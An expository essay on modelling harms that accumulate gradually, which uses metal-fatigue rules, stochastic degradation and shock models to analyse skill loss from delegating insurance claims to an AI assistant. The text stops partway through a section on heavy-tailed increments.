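# Modelling harms that accumulate gradually

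## What it means for harm to accumulate

Harm accumulates when many small actions or exposures add up to damage that none of them would cause alone. A bridge can crack after millions of lorries have crossed it, although each lorry weighed far less than the bridge could carry. Farmland can turn to desert over decades without any single bad harvest being the cause. Engineers and ecologists model such processes by tracking the total damage, what adds to it, what repairs it and how much the system can bear. Researchers have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI, whose effect on a user may be too small to notice in any single conversation.

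*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) defines accumulative risk as risk that develops as exchanges between people and AI repeat, persist and feed back on one another. It depends on the history of many actions rather than on any one of them. Event-based risk is the chance and severity of a single identifiable incident, such as a leaked file or an explosion. The same harm can involve both. A trajectory, the whole sequence of actions, outputs and states over time, may contain recognisable incidents, and slow damage may lead to a sudden catastrophe.

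### A worker and an assistant

Suppose a worker who assesses insurance claims hands ten of them to an AI assistant every day and does the rest herself. She gets no practice from the claims she hands over, so her ability to assess a claim without help declines very slightly each day. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes a similar loss of clinical skill, in which individual acts of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but together wear the skill away.

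Suppose a test of unaided skill has a top mark of 100, the worker starts at 100, and each claim she hands over costs her 0.05 points. (The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.) The 0.05 points are the *increment*, the small amount of harm that one action adds. The *damage state* is the running total of harm, here the points she has lost so far. *Recovery* is whatever brings the total back down, and in her case it comes from the claims she still does herself. One equation connects them:

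damage tomorrow = damage today + increments − recovery

In symbols, D(t+1) = D(t) + I(t) − R(t), where t counts working days. Her increments are half a point a day, and no realistic test could distinguish that from the effect of a bad night's sleep.

A *threshold* is a level of the damage state at which the system fails or changes abruptly. The worker might reach one at 20 points if she can no longer follow a difficult claim well enough to work on it alone. She would then stop practising, and her recovery would stop too.

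A *trigger* is an event that causes collapse only because earlier damage has weakened the system. If the assistant goes offline for an afternoon in her first week, she only works more slowly. A year later, the same outage might leave a pile of claims that nobody can settle correctly. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) distinguishes triggers from underlying stresses in whole societies. Lightning starts a forest fire, but several seasons of drought determine how far it burns. Triggers take seconds to weeks and are mostly unpredictable in time and place, whereas stresses build over years or decades, so analysts can track them. Lawrence and colleagues criticise "trigger fixation", the habit of explaining a crisis by the event that set it off. Their account of COVID-19 shows the harm this can do. After the pandemic, health systems largely went back to their old arrangements,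 but with exhausted staff and more vaccine misinformation, which left them weaker against the next virus.

### Plateau, steady rise or collapse

Even if the increments stay at half a point a day, the worker's case can end differently if the recovery and the threshold change.

In the first version, she regains 2% of her accumulated loss each day, because the skills she lost most recently come back fastest. Early on she has little to regain, so the damage grows by almost the full half point a day. The damage stops growing at 25 points, where 2% of the loss equals the half point added each day. In the second version, she regains a fixed 0.4 points a day however much she has lost, so the damage rises by 0.1 points a day until she has no skill left to lose. The third version has the same 2% recovery as the first, but she stops practising once her loss passes a threshold of 20 points.

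| Working days | 2% recovery, no threshold | Fixed recovery of 0.4 points | 2% recovery, threshold at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.9 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 250 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 100 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 100 |

After 100 days, the worker with fixed recovery looks by far the best off. By day 250 she is as badly off as the worker on the plateau, and from then on she is worse off. The first and third columns are identical until day 80, when the damage passes 20 points, so measuring skill before that day could not distinguish the two cases. The threshold's position matters as much as its existence. A threshold of 30 points would have made no difference, because the damage would have levelled off at 25.

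These versions all assume that the worker hands over ten claims a day regardless of how things go. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, drop that assumption. Their model runs skill from 0 to 1 and follows it together with p, the fraction of tasks the person delegates. Practice raises skill and delegation lets it decay, with a number Δ setting the strength of the decay. If p stays fixed, skill always settles at

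(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, a person's skill levels off at about 0.67 if they delegate a fifth of the work and at 0.33 if they delegate half, regardless of the level they started at.

The dynamics change when people adjust their reliance to results, delegating more whenever the assistant's work scores better than their own. Lower skill then leads to more delegation, which lowers skill further. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this loop has two stable end states, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with full delegation and no skill. Which one a person reaches depends on where they start. For example, with Δ = 2 and an assistant with a skill of 0.5, a worker who is exactly as good as the assistant drifts to full skill if she begins by delegating less than a third of her tasks, and to no skill if she begins with more. One third is therefore a threshold in this example, although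 crossing it causes no abrupt change.

Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations partly because they are tractable, and did not calibrate the model to human data. They present it as a guide to the kinds of behaviour that are possible, so a third should not be taken as a safe level for real workplaces. The model does show that ordinary forgetting is enough to cause collapse, without any hidden threshold in human psychology, provided that people base how much they delegate on recent performance.

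### One person, many people, connected systems

The worker's loss accumulates over time in a single person. Even in this case, adding up the harm from each step can give the wrong total, because an early step may change the size of a later one. Li and colleagues point out that a request for personal information becomes more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and that details a user shared for separate tasks reveal more in combination. A later reply can also correct an earlier mistake. A long history of use is not harmful in itself. People learn through repetition, and Li and colleagues cite research in which users of AI companions reported feeling less lonely just after using them. Anyone who claims that harm is accumulating therefore has to name the bad outcome and show that it is growing.

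Harm can also accumulate across many people at once. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, observe that a harm may look improbable per interaction but highly probable per year, because the yearly figure covers many users over many days. If the chance of harm is one in a million per interaction, a service with ten million interactions a year should expect about ten cases and will almost certainly see at least one. This calculation treats each interaction as independent, so it does not capture effects that build up in the same people, as in Gasiola and colleagues' example of social media posts that each affect a reader's mental health a little.

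Sometimes each contribution is too small for its victim to feel. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a large group of torturers who each press a button once, raising the voltage of an electric shock by the same tiny amount. No single press makes a difference the victim can detect, yet the full shock of 1,000 volts is excruciating. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, uses the case to separate impact from harm. Each press raises the voltage, a measurable impact, but the pain, which is the harm, may feel the same from one press to the next. A model therefore needs a record of the impact and a rule that converts it into harm. For the claims worker, points on a test are the impact and wrongly settled claims are the harm.

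Spiekermann adds that some acts seem negligible only because of how we divide them up. A short Sunday drive may have no perceptible effect on the climate, but the same driver's emissions over a year do have one. The claims worker is like the driver, because her own delegation over a year is large enough to measure. Parfit's torturers never repeat their act, so there is no larger individual pattern to examine.

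The number of people affected also affects whether each person can recover. If one worker loses 20 points, her colleagues can check her claims and help her relearn. If her two hundred colleagues use the same assistant and also lose 20 points each, she has nobody to ask, even though her own loss is no larger.

Finally, harm can accumulate across systems that weaken one another. Suppose the insurer's regulator recruits its inspectors from former claims staff. As the insurer's staff lose skill, the regulator gets weaker recruits, and as inspections get weaker, bad habits at the insurer last longer. If each organisation takes on half a point of new damage a day and recovers from 2% of its existing damage daily, each levels off at 25 points on its own. If each also gains new damage every day equal to 1% of the other's total, both level off at 50. If that spillover is 2%, it cancels the recovery,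 and the damage in each rises by half a point a day without levelling off, even though neither organisation uses AI any more than before.

Lawrence and colleagues list the spread of AI among fourteen such global stresses because they say it affects the economy, infrastructure, energy and government at the same time. The accumulative existential-risk hypothesis extends the same logic to the collapse of civilisation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this hypothesis with sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine.

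### Why probability times severity leaves out history

Most formal risk assessment starts from events. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the expected damage from one event as its probability multiplied by its consequence, E(d) = p × d. A flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do €5 million of damage carries a risk of €50,000 a year. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces many product-safety standards back to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words.

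This is enough for many hazards. One flood usually doesn't change the chance of another, and when an assistant reveals a dangerous recipe, the harm comes from one identifiable reply.

The expected cost of a harmful event is its probability, p, multiplied by its damage, d, but earlier events can change either one. Kasirzadeh illustrates the formula with an AI system that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, at an average liability cost of $500,000, for an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. If a doctor reads the advice first and catches nine errors in ten, the expected cost falls to $500. If a year of relying on the system weakens the doctor's judgement until she catches only five in ten, the expected cost rises to $2,500, although the AI system has not changed. The formula gives the right answer on both dates if p is right. But neither p nor d records what happened before,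 so calculating how p changed during the year requires a second equation that carries the damage state forward from day to day.

Adding more events to an expected-risk calculation does not capture how harm accumulates. Expected risk is the sum of each event's probability times its severity, so the total does not depend on the order of events. A month of heavy delegation followed by a month of practice gets the same total as the reverse, though the two sequences leave the worker with different levels of skill.

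The classic definition of risk is broader than likelihood multiplied by consequences. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) describe risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A scenario can be a full year of delegation. Slow harm is excluded because assessors habitually treat a scenario as a single incident, which can be convenient for the company being assessed. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company that assesses its own product picks the interpretation of probability that gives the lowest score. Calculating probability per interaction is one such interpretation.

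Some scoring schemes give gradual harm a lower score than sudden harm. The chipmaker NVIDIA, in a framework that applied from August 2025, scores hazards on their frequency, duration, speed of onset, detectability and predictability. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) assigns 2 points to instantaneous onset and 0.5 to "gradual / cumulative" onset. A frequent, permanent, random and hidden hazard scores the maximum of 64 if it is sudden and 40 if it is gradual. Slow harm leaves time to act, which supports a lower score, but only if someone has noticed the harm. The scheme applies the full reduction even to hazards it rates as hidden.

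### Terms from machine learning

Several questions about accumulation in AI concern how developers train the systems, and discussing them requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. The learning system is called the *agent*. At each step, the agent is in a *state*, its current situation, and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a *trajectory*, a sequence of these steps.

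In most versions, later rewards count for less than immediate ones. This is called *discounting*, and the designer does it by picking a number slightly below 1 and multiplying each reward by it once for every step of delay. At 0.99 per day, a loss 100 days away counts for 37% of its size, and a loss 250 days away for 8%. A slow harm can therefore shrink to almost nothing in the calculation even when the designer has included it.

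Chat assistants usually have no natural score to learn from, so developers use *training on human ratings*. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the reward. In the insurance case, the assistant is the agent, the current claim is the state and the assistant's assessment is the action. A rater compares two assessments of the same claim and prefers the clearer or more accurate one. Neither the state nor the reward includes the 0.05 points of skill that the worker loses by not assessing the claim herself.

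## Rules for adding up damage, from metal fatigue

The claims worker's loss of 0.05 points per claim was an invented number. Engineers can measure the equivalent damage in metal parts, and a century of tests shows how well the simplest rule for adding it up predicts failure.

Metal fatigue is the cracking of a part under repeated loads, each too small to break it alone. Schijve's *Fatigue of Structures and Materials in the 20th Century* traces the problem to the steam engines, locomotives and pumps of the industrial revolution, whose parts broke after long service without any visible bending.

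### Stress–life curves and the Palmgren–Miner rule

A stress–life curve, or S–N curve, records how many identical load cycles a material or joint survives at each level of stress (force per unit of area). To draw one, a laboratory loads a specimen up and down by the same amount until it breaks, then repeats the test on fresh specimens at other stress levels. On logarithmic scales the middle of the curve is close to a straight line, which means that life falls as a power of stress:

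N = C / S^m

Here N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the stress, and C and m are constants from the tests. For welded steel m is about 3, so doubling the stress should cut the life to about an eighth. Zhang and Maddox (2009), in *Investigation of Fatigue Damage to Welded Joints under Variable Amplitude Loading Spectra*, plot one joint that lasted 546,600 cycles at a stress range of 120 newtons per square millimetre and another that lasted 60,100 at 240.

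Real parts carry a mixture of loads, and the Palmgren–Miner rule is the standard way to combine them. If a part would survive N₁ cycles of one load and has had n₁ of them, it has used up n₁/N₁ of its life. The rule adds these shares over all the loads:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

The part should fail when D reaches 1. Suppose a part has carried three sizes of load:

| Load | Cycles so far (n) | Cycles to failure (N) | Share of life used (n/N) |
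|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 30,000 | 100,000 | 0.3 |
| Heavy | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.8 |

The remaining 0.2 would allow another 200,000 light cycles or 200 heavy ones. In the terms of the previous section, D is the damage state, one cycle's increment is 1/N, the threshold is 1 and there is no recovery.

Rare heavy loads can cause a large share of the total damage. Fatemi's course slides, *Fatigue from Variable Amplitude Loading*, give the example of a ball bearing that lasts 200 million cycles under a load of 1 kilonewton and 30 million under 2 kilonewtons. If a tenth of the cycles are at the higher load, the bearing should last about 130 million cycles, and the higher load does 43% of the damage.

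Palmgren proposed the rule in 1924 because he needed a way to estimate the life of ball bearings under changing loads (Schijve, 2009, *Fatigue of Structures and Materials*), but he offered no derivation. Miner supplied one in 1945. He assumed that a material can absorb a fixed amount of work before it fails, and that every cycle of a given size uses up the same amount of that work.

Under that assumption, the order of the loads does not affect the total damage, and a heavy load cannot change the effect of a later light one. A load too small to ever break a new part has an infinite N, so it adds nothing to D however often it is repeated, even if the part is already cracked. Real metal departs from all of these predictions to some degree.

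### How far real failures depart from 1

Miner's own specimens, mostly aluminium-alloy sheet, failed at values of D between 0.61 and 1.45, with an average close to 1. Results from later tests varied much more. Schijve reproduces Schütz's collection of 86 test series. In the 57 series where the average stress changed a lot along with the size of the cycles, D at failure ranged from 0.15 to 2.0 and averaged 0.6. A part that fails at 0.15 has lasted only 15% as long as the rule predicts. In the 29 series with a constant average stress and random cycle sizes, D at failure ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 and averaged 1.05.

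Zhang and Maddox isolated one cause of the spread. They tested three welded joints of the same type under the same stress ranges, applied the same number of times in repeating blocks of 14,482 cycles. Only the level around which the stress moved was different. In one joint every cycle went down from the same high tension, in another every cycle was centred on the same middle value, and in the third every cycle went up from the same low value. Under the Palmgren–Miner rule, all three should have the same life. They failed at D = 0.41, 0.75 and 4.08, so one joint lasted about ten times as long as another. Chance accounts for some variation too, since two joints of another type failed at 0.46 and 0.63 under identical loading.

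Designers deal with this by keeping D well below 1. Schütz suggested replacing 1 with the value parts had reached in tests under similar load histories. In *Effective notch stress, random fatigue limit, and non-linear damage accumulation*, Slange, Deul and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate model for welded joints in ships and offshore structures. Its predictions are right on average, with a mean D at failure of 1, but they still recommend that designers allow a D of only 0.2, a fivefold margin, because individual joints vary so much.

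Despite these errors, the Palmgren–Miner rule "remains by far the most used rule in fatigue design", according to *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019). Fatemi explains that the rule is still used because it is simple and because no proposed replacement agrees better with data from many kinds of test.

### Why the order of loads can matter

In most of the replacements, damage grows along a curve. One example is the rule D = (n/N)^x, with x = 2 for high loads and x = 4 for low ones. Damage grows slowly at first and faster later under both loads, but more of it comes late in life under low loads.

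Suppose a part uses up half of its high-load life and then switches to the low load. At the switch, D is 0.5² = 0.25. A part that had carried only the low load would reach the same D after 0.71 of its life, because 0.71⁴ is about 0.25. The switched part therefore has 29% of its low-load life left, and it fails when the life fractions add up to 0.5 + 0.29 = 0.79.

In the reverse order, half a life at the low load gives D = 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. At the high load, the part would reach that value after a quarter of its life, so three quarters remain, and the fractions of life used add up to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 at failure. The high load does more harm when it comes first because it quickly brings the part to the stage at which low loads are destructive.

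*Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, a review by Manson and Halford for NASA, describes this as the usual pattern in tests with two load levels. It also shows that the plain sum is safe if damage, plotted against the fraction of life used, follows the same curve at every load. The fractions then always add up to 1 at failure, however curved the line is. With x = 4 for both loads, for example, using half the life at one leaves exactly half the life at the other. In this kind of model, the order of the loads matters only if their curves have different shapes.

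Other materials and shapes show the opposite pattern. Schijve reports sums above 5 for notched aluminium specimens when the high load came first. A strong pull permanently stretches the metal at the root of the notch. When the pull ends, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched part, and this leftover compression protects it against later loads. In a test on riveted joints, adding one severe cycle to the end of each period of several hundred thousand cycles made the joints last about six times as long, although the Palmgren–Miner rule predicts a slightly shorter life. The severe cycle had to end with a pull to have this effect. When it ended with a push, it left tension instead of compression, and the joints failed much sooner.

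The effect can depend on as little as half a cycle. In an example Fatemi gives, a specimen with a hole in it lasted another 460,000 light cycles after 9.5 heavy ones, but one given 10 heavy cycles lasted only another 63,000. Materials that lack metal's ability to stretch have their own order effects. *Progressive Damage Modelling and Fatigue Life Prediction of Plain-weave Composite Laminates* (2021) reports that in a woven composite already damaged by an impact, low loads followed by high ones did more harm than the reverse. High loads mainly break the fibres and hold back damage to the material between them, while low loads mainly damage that material.

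Schijve concludes that no single number can describe fatigue damage. A full description would include the crack's size, the leftover stresses and the changes in the metal around the crack tip. A model that tracks only D will give the same forecast for the specimens with 9.5 and 10 heavy cycles, even though one has seven times the remaining life of the other.

### Loads that seem too small to count

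In many steels the stress–life curve levels off at a low stress called the fatigue limit. Below this limit, a new part appears to last indefinitely. Schijve explains that tiny cracks may still form just below the limit, but they stop at barriers such as the boundaries between the metal's crystals.

Aluminium and copper alloys generally have no fatigue limit, so even small repeated loads eventually break them. The usual explanation is that carbon and nitrogen atoms in steel lodge in the crystal defects that let metal slip, and pin those defects in place at low stress. Most aluminium and copper alloys lack this pinning, so they slip a little in every cycle. Even for steel, an infinite life is hard to prove, and Slange and colleagues call the limit a hypothesis. A billion cycles would take four years at eight cycles a second, the fastest rate in Zhang and Maddox's tests.

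A limit measured on new parts may also be too high for damaged ones. Once a heavy load has started a crack, loads below the limit may be enough to extend it. Zhang and Maddox tested this by adding smaller and smaller load cycles to the mixture. In the weaker type of joint, cycles at only 27% of the fatigue limit did as much damage as a straight extension of the stress–life curve predicts. In the stronger type, cycles at 70% of the limit also did the predicted damage, but those at 46% did less.

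Ignoring small loads because each is negligible can change which of two load histories looks more dangerous. Schijve calculates the life of a part under two histories, one of which contains many more small cycles. If cycles below the fatigue limit are ignored, the predicted life is 66,000 hours under the history with more small cycles and 37,000 hours under the other. Counting those cycles in line with the extended curve changes the predictions to 7,000 and 23,000 hours respectively.

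### Paris' law, where damage speeds up damage

The Palmgren–Miner rule counts cycles and never looks at the crack. Paris' law, which grew out of a 1961 paper by Paris, Gomez and Anderson, describes the crack directly:

da/dN = C (ΔK)^m

The left side is how much a crack of length a grows in one cycle. ΔK measures how strongly each cycle stresses the crack tip, and is proportional to the stress range times the square root of the crack's length. C and m again come from experiments, but they are not the constants of the stress–life curve. A longer crack has a larger ΔK, so it grows faster under the same load.

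With m = 4, a common textbook value, the growth per cycle is proportional to the square of the crack's length, so a crack that doubles in length grows four times as fast. Suppose a crack starts at 1 mm and the part breaks when it reaches 16 mm. If the load and the geometry factor stay constant, the first millimetre of growth takes 53% of the remaining life, and the last eight millimetres take 7%. An inspector who checked the part halfway through that life would find a crack still under 2 mm long and could easily conclude that the part had most of its life left.

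This acceleration does not by itself make the order of loads matter. In 1956 Shanley proposed measuring damage by crack length, which would grow exponentially along the same curve at every stress level. Schijve points out that this leads to the Palmgren–Miner rule, for the reason Manson and Halford give. A linear sum of life fractions can therefore hold even when damage is hardly visible for most of a part's life and then grows very quickly.

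The crack length at which the part breaks depends on the load. In an example of Schijve's, a 2 mm crack could grow to 20 mm under a low load before the part failed, but switching to a high load might break the part at once. The high load is then a trigger in the sense used in the previous section.

Paris' law holds only in the middle range of ΔK. Schijve describes a lower boundary, below which long cracks stop growing, and an upper boundary, at which the part breaks. The law also fits very short cracks poorly. Pearson found in 1975 that they grew much faster than long cracks at similar values of ΔK, and later work showed that they could grow even below the lower boundary. The law is therefore least reliable at the start, when repair would be cheapest.

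### Rainflow counting

Both approaches need cycles to count, but the load on a bridge or an aircraft wing rises and falls irregularly. Rainflow counting, which Tatsuo Endo and M. Matsuishi developed in Japan in 1968, converts such a record into complete cycles. The name comes from turning the graph on its side and imagining rain running down it as if down a series of roofs. The same result comes from a simpler procedure:

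1. Keep only the turning points, where the load stops rising and starts falling or the reverse.
2. For a history that repeats, start at the highest peak.
3. Look at four turning points in a row. If the middle two lie within the range of the outer two, count the middle pair as one cycle and delete it.
4. Return to the start and repeat until no such pair remains. What is left is the largest cycle.

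An example from Fatemi has the turning points 25, 5, 14, −14, 16, 2, 7, −12 and 25. In the first four, the movement between 5 and 14 lies inside the fall from 25 to −14, so it counts as a cycle with a range of 9. Deleting it leaves 25, −14, 16, 2, 7, −12 and 25. Next, 2 and 7 form a cycle with a range of 5. Once they are deleted, 16 and −12 form a cycle with a range of 28. The remaining points, 25, −14 and 25, form one cycle with a range of 39.

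If life falls with the cube of the stress range, the cycle of 39 does 72% of the damage, the cycle of 28 does 27%, and the two small ones together do about 1%. Counting each separate rise or fall as half a cycle would lower the total by 28%, because small interruptions would break up the largest swings. Rainflow counting keeps those swings whole, which matches how metal behaves. After a small interruption closes, the metal continues along its earlier stress-strain path.

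The method can also reveal a cycle that nobody planned. In another of Fatemi's examples, a shaft carries three cycles between −500 and 500 megapascals and then ten between 0 and 650. The change from one pattern to the other creates a single cycle from −500 to 650, which accounts for 65% of the calculated damage.

Engineers now also use rainflow counting for other things that wear out, such as batteries, whose controllers can use it to estimate how much each charge degrades the battery. But the method outputs a list of cycle sizes, and *Probabilistic characterization of the effect of transient stochastic loads* (2020) notes that it ignores the order in which the loads arrived. It therefore cannot distinguish the two sequences that failed at 0.79 and 1.25.

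### Applying these rules to AI use

The most transferable idea is to weight different actions differently before adding them up. Counting conversations or hours gives every use of an assistant the same weight, like counting bicycles and lorries equally when estimating wear on a bridge. A worker who hands over one unusual insurance claim may lose more practice than one who hands over ten routine claims. A reversal like the one in Schijve's two load histories could also mislead anyone comparing AI products. A product with many tiny effects may look safer than one with a few larger effects only because the assessor rounded the tiny effects down to zero.

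Manson and Halford's condition also suggests an experiment. Researchers could give two groups the same number of assisted and unaided tasks, with one doing most of the assisted tasks early and the other late. They could then test everyone's unaided skill after the same rest period. If the groups differed, total past use would not be enough to predict harm, and a log would also have to record the order of events.

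The main obstacle is that nobody has measured N for any harm from AI. Engineers measure it by breaking nearly identical specimens under a constant load. Researchers cannot ethically have people delegate their work to AI until their judgement fails, people vary far more than steel plates, and it is often unclear what would count as failure. Even where N had been measured, the failures in Schütz's collection occurred at values of D from 0.15 to 3.0. For now, both the weights and the limit of 1 in a damage score for AI use would be guesses, even if the score looked precise.

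AI harms such as lost skill, disclosed secrets and misplaced trust also have no common unit, so adding them together would require someone to decide how to weigh them against each other. Even a single metal part needs more than one number to describe its condition, so it seems better to keep a separate total for each harm and model the links between them.

Finally, D can only rise in the Palmgren–Miner rule, whereas the claims worker can regain skill through practice. She can also change her own load, which a bridge cannot do. If her skill slips, she may delegate more, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, or notice the decline and cut back. A model of this kind of harm needs an equation for how use responds to damage, and none of the fatigue rules has one.

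## Random wear, and whether many small steps or one large one causes failure

Engineers can estimate how long a part will last without breaking it if they can measure its wear as it grows. They project when the wear will reach a level they have chosen to count as failure. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, note that this works even when few or none of the tested units have failed. That makes the method more promising for modelling human skill than the stress–life curve, because researchers could test people's unaided work repeatedly and stop long before anyone came to harm.

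One of their examples follows 15 lasers used in telecommunications. An ageing laser needs more current to give the same light, and it counts as failed once the current has risen by 10%. The lasers reach that line at different times, so a single threshold produces a whole spread of failure times. The moment of reaching it is the *first-passage time*:

T = the earliest t at which D(t) ≥ b

Here D(t) is the damage state and b is the threshold. T is random because the path of the damage is random.

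### Damage that only rises, and damage that can fall

A *gamma process* describes damage that never decreases, such as the wear on a tyre. The damage added over t days follows a gamma distribution with shape αt and scale β, so its mean is αβt and its variance is αβ²t. The amounts added in separate periods are independent. *The duration of load effect in lumber as stochastic degradation* (2017) explains the process as the limit of a series of jumps that become ever smaller and more frequent. Reliability engineers have used it since 1975, according to van Noortwijk's *A survey of the application of gamma processes in maintenance* (2009). Because the damage never decreases, the chance of failure by day t is the chance that a gamma variable with shape αt and scale β is at least b.

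A *Wiener process with drift* lets damage fall as well as rise:

D(t) = μt + σW(t)

The drift μ is the average change per day. W(t) is noise whose change over t days follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t, and σ scales this noise. The first-passage time then follows an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean b/μ and variance bσ²/μ³.

Suppose the claims worker loses an average of 0.1 points of skill per day, after recovery, with a daily variance of 0.1. Her threshold is 20 points. The gamma process then has α = 0.1 and β = 1, and the Wiener process has μ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.1.

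| Working days | Chance of having reached 20 points, gamma | Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 10% | 12% |
| 200 | 47% | 54% |
| 250 | 84% | 87% |
| 300 | 98% | 97% |

A forecast without randomness would put her failure on day 200 exactly. With it, about one worker in ten gets there by day 150.

The two models nearly agree here, but they differ in what can happen after a worker crosses the threshold. In the Wiener model, 54% of workers have reached the 20-point threshold by day 200, but only 50% would be at or above it on that day, because the other 4% would have dropped back below it. If a worker gives up unaided work as soon as she reaches the threshold, she cannot drop back, so 54% is the right figure.

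If recovery exactly balances damage on average, μ is zero. The worker is then certain to reach the threshold eventually, but the average wait is infinite. With the same daily noise, her chance of reaching it within 500 days is under 0.5%, and that chance rises to one half only after about 8,800 working days, or 35 years. So a small steady drift is far more dangerous than noise of this size.

Neither process can reproduce the case of the worker whose loss levelled off at 25 points. In the Wiener model, loss is as likely to fall when it is at 19 points as when it is at 1, whereas her recovery increased as her loss grew.

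A fall in measured damage may also be a measurement error, so Clark and colleagues write each measurement as the true path plus an error term. *On competing risk and degradation processes* uses a visible marker to track damage that nobody can observe directly. The marker follows a Wiener process, and the hidden damage equals the highest value the marker has reached so far. This suits damage that cannot heal, but it would be too harsh for skill, since one bad test would count against a person permanently.

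Results also depend heavily on the threshold b. In the gamma model, lowering the claims worker's threshold from 20 points to 15 raises her chance of failure by day 150 from 10% to 47%. Anyone forecasting an AI harm this way should therefore try several values of b.

In most cases, Clark and colleagues recommend instead fitting a curve to each unit, with its own slope, because this makes it easier to include known causes of wear such as temperature. This seems right for people too, because both processes above give every worker the same average rate of loss, and real workers surely differ in how fast they forget.

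### Shocks, and wear that makes them fatal

Shock models treat damage as a series of separate hits, each with a size and a waiting time before the next. *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold* (2010) describes the two basic versions. In a *cumulative* shock model, the system fails when the sum of the shocks reaches a threshold. In an *extreme* shock model, it fails when one shock exceeds a threshold, and smaller shocks cause no lasting damage.

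Under these models, two systems can have the same average life even though only one is worth replacing as it ages. If shocks average 1 point and the threshold for their sum is 100, a cumulative system lasts about 100 shocks. If each shock has a 1% chance of being fatal, an extreme system also lasts 100 shocks on average. After 99 shocks, the cumulative system is probably close to failure and worth replacing. An extreme system that has survived 99 shocks is as good as new, so replacing it would achieve nothing. Event-based risk assessment fits the extreme model exactly, because past shocks have no bearing on the next one.

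Most real systems have some of both, and several models combine them:

- In *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (2019), every shock adds to the wear, and a large enough one breaks the component at once.
- *Reliability Analysis of Systems Subject To Mutually Dependent Competing Failure Processes* (2019) adds a second, lower threshold for shocks. A shock between the two leaves the system running, but it wears faster from then on.
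- In *A random shock model with mixed effect* (2014), the chance that a shock is fatal depends on the system's age, and the shocks it survives add wear.

The simplest way to make the idea of erosion followed by a trigger exact is to let wear reduce strength one for one. A system with strength c when new fails at time t if a shock X arrives with

X ≥ c − D(t)

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the insurer's staff can cope with an AI outage of up to 40 hours while their skills are intact, and that each point of lost skill shortens this limit by an hour. There are ten outages a year, lasting 5 hours on average. If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one lasts longer than x hours is e^(−x/5). If they instead follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 and the same average, the chance is (2.5/x)². This falls much more slowly for long outages,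 since doubling the length only divides the chance by four.

| Outage lengths | Average wait for a collapse, full skill | After losing 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 300 years | 5.5 years |
| Pareto | 26 years | 6.4 years |

The two insurers look much alike after the erosion, but the loss of skill raised the risk 55-fold with exponential outages and only fourfold with Pareto outages. Someone investigating a collapse at the first insurer should put nearly all the blame on the lost skill. At the second, long outages were a serious danger from the start, and retraining the staff would remove only three quarters of the risk. How much erosion matters depends on the shocks, so there is reason to collect data on both.

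Strength can also go up. The 2010 paper on extreme shocks allows for a rising threshold. For example, a short outage could prompt the insurer to rehearse working without the assistant.

### Conspiracies and catastrophes

If the total damage is much larger than expected, the cause may be many slightly oversized increments or a single enormous one. An analyst can often use probability theory to work out which is more likely before looking at the records. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call the first explanation a *conspiracy* and the second a *catastrophe*.

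Whether many small steps or one large one causes failure depends on the tail of the step-size distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of a step larger than x shrinks as x grows. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this chance shrinks more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed, and the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Earthquake deaths behave like a heavy-tailed quantity. Nair and colleagues cite an estimate of 320,627 deaths worldwide in 2010, of which about 316,000 came from the earthquake in Haiti. The high total was due to that one earthquake and had almost nothing to do with the number of earthquakes that year.

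The formal versions compare the largest of n independent increments with their sum. Under the catastrophe principle,

P(largest > t) / P(sum > t) → 1 as t grows,

so when the sum passes a very high level, one increment has almost certainly passed it alone. Under the conspiracy principle the same ratio goes to 0. For two exponential increments with mean 1, the ratio is close to 2/(1 + t), which is 18% at t = 10 and 2% at t = 100. Nair and colleagues note that all common light-tailed distributions satisfy the conspiracy principle. Almost all common heavy-tailed ones satisfy the catastrophe principle, though some pathological ones do not.

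Now take 100 independent increments with a mean of 1 and suppose they add up to 150 instead of the expected 100.

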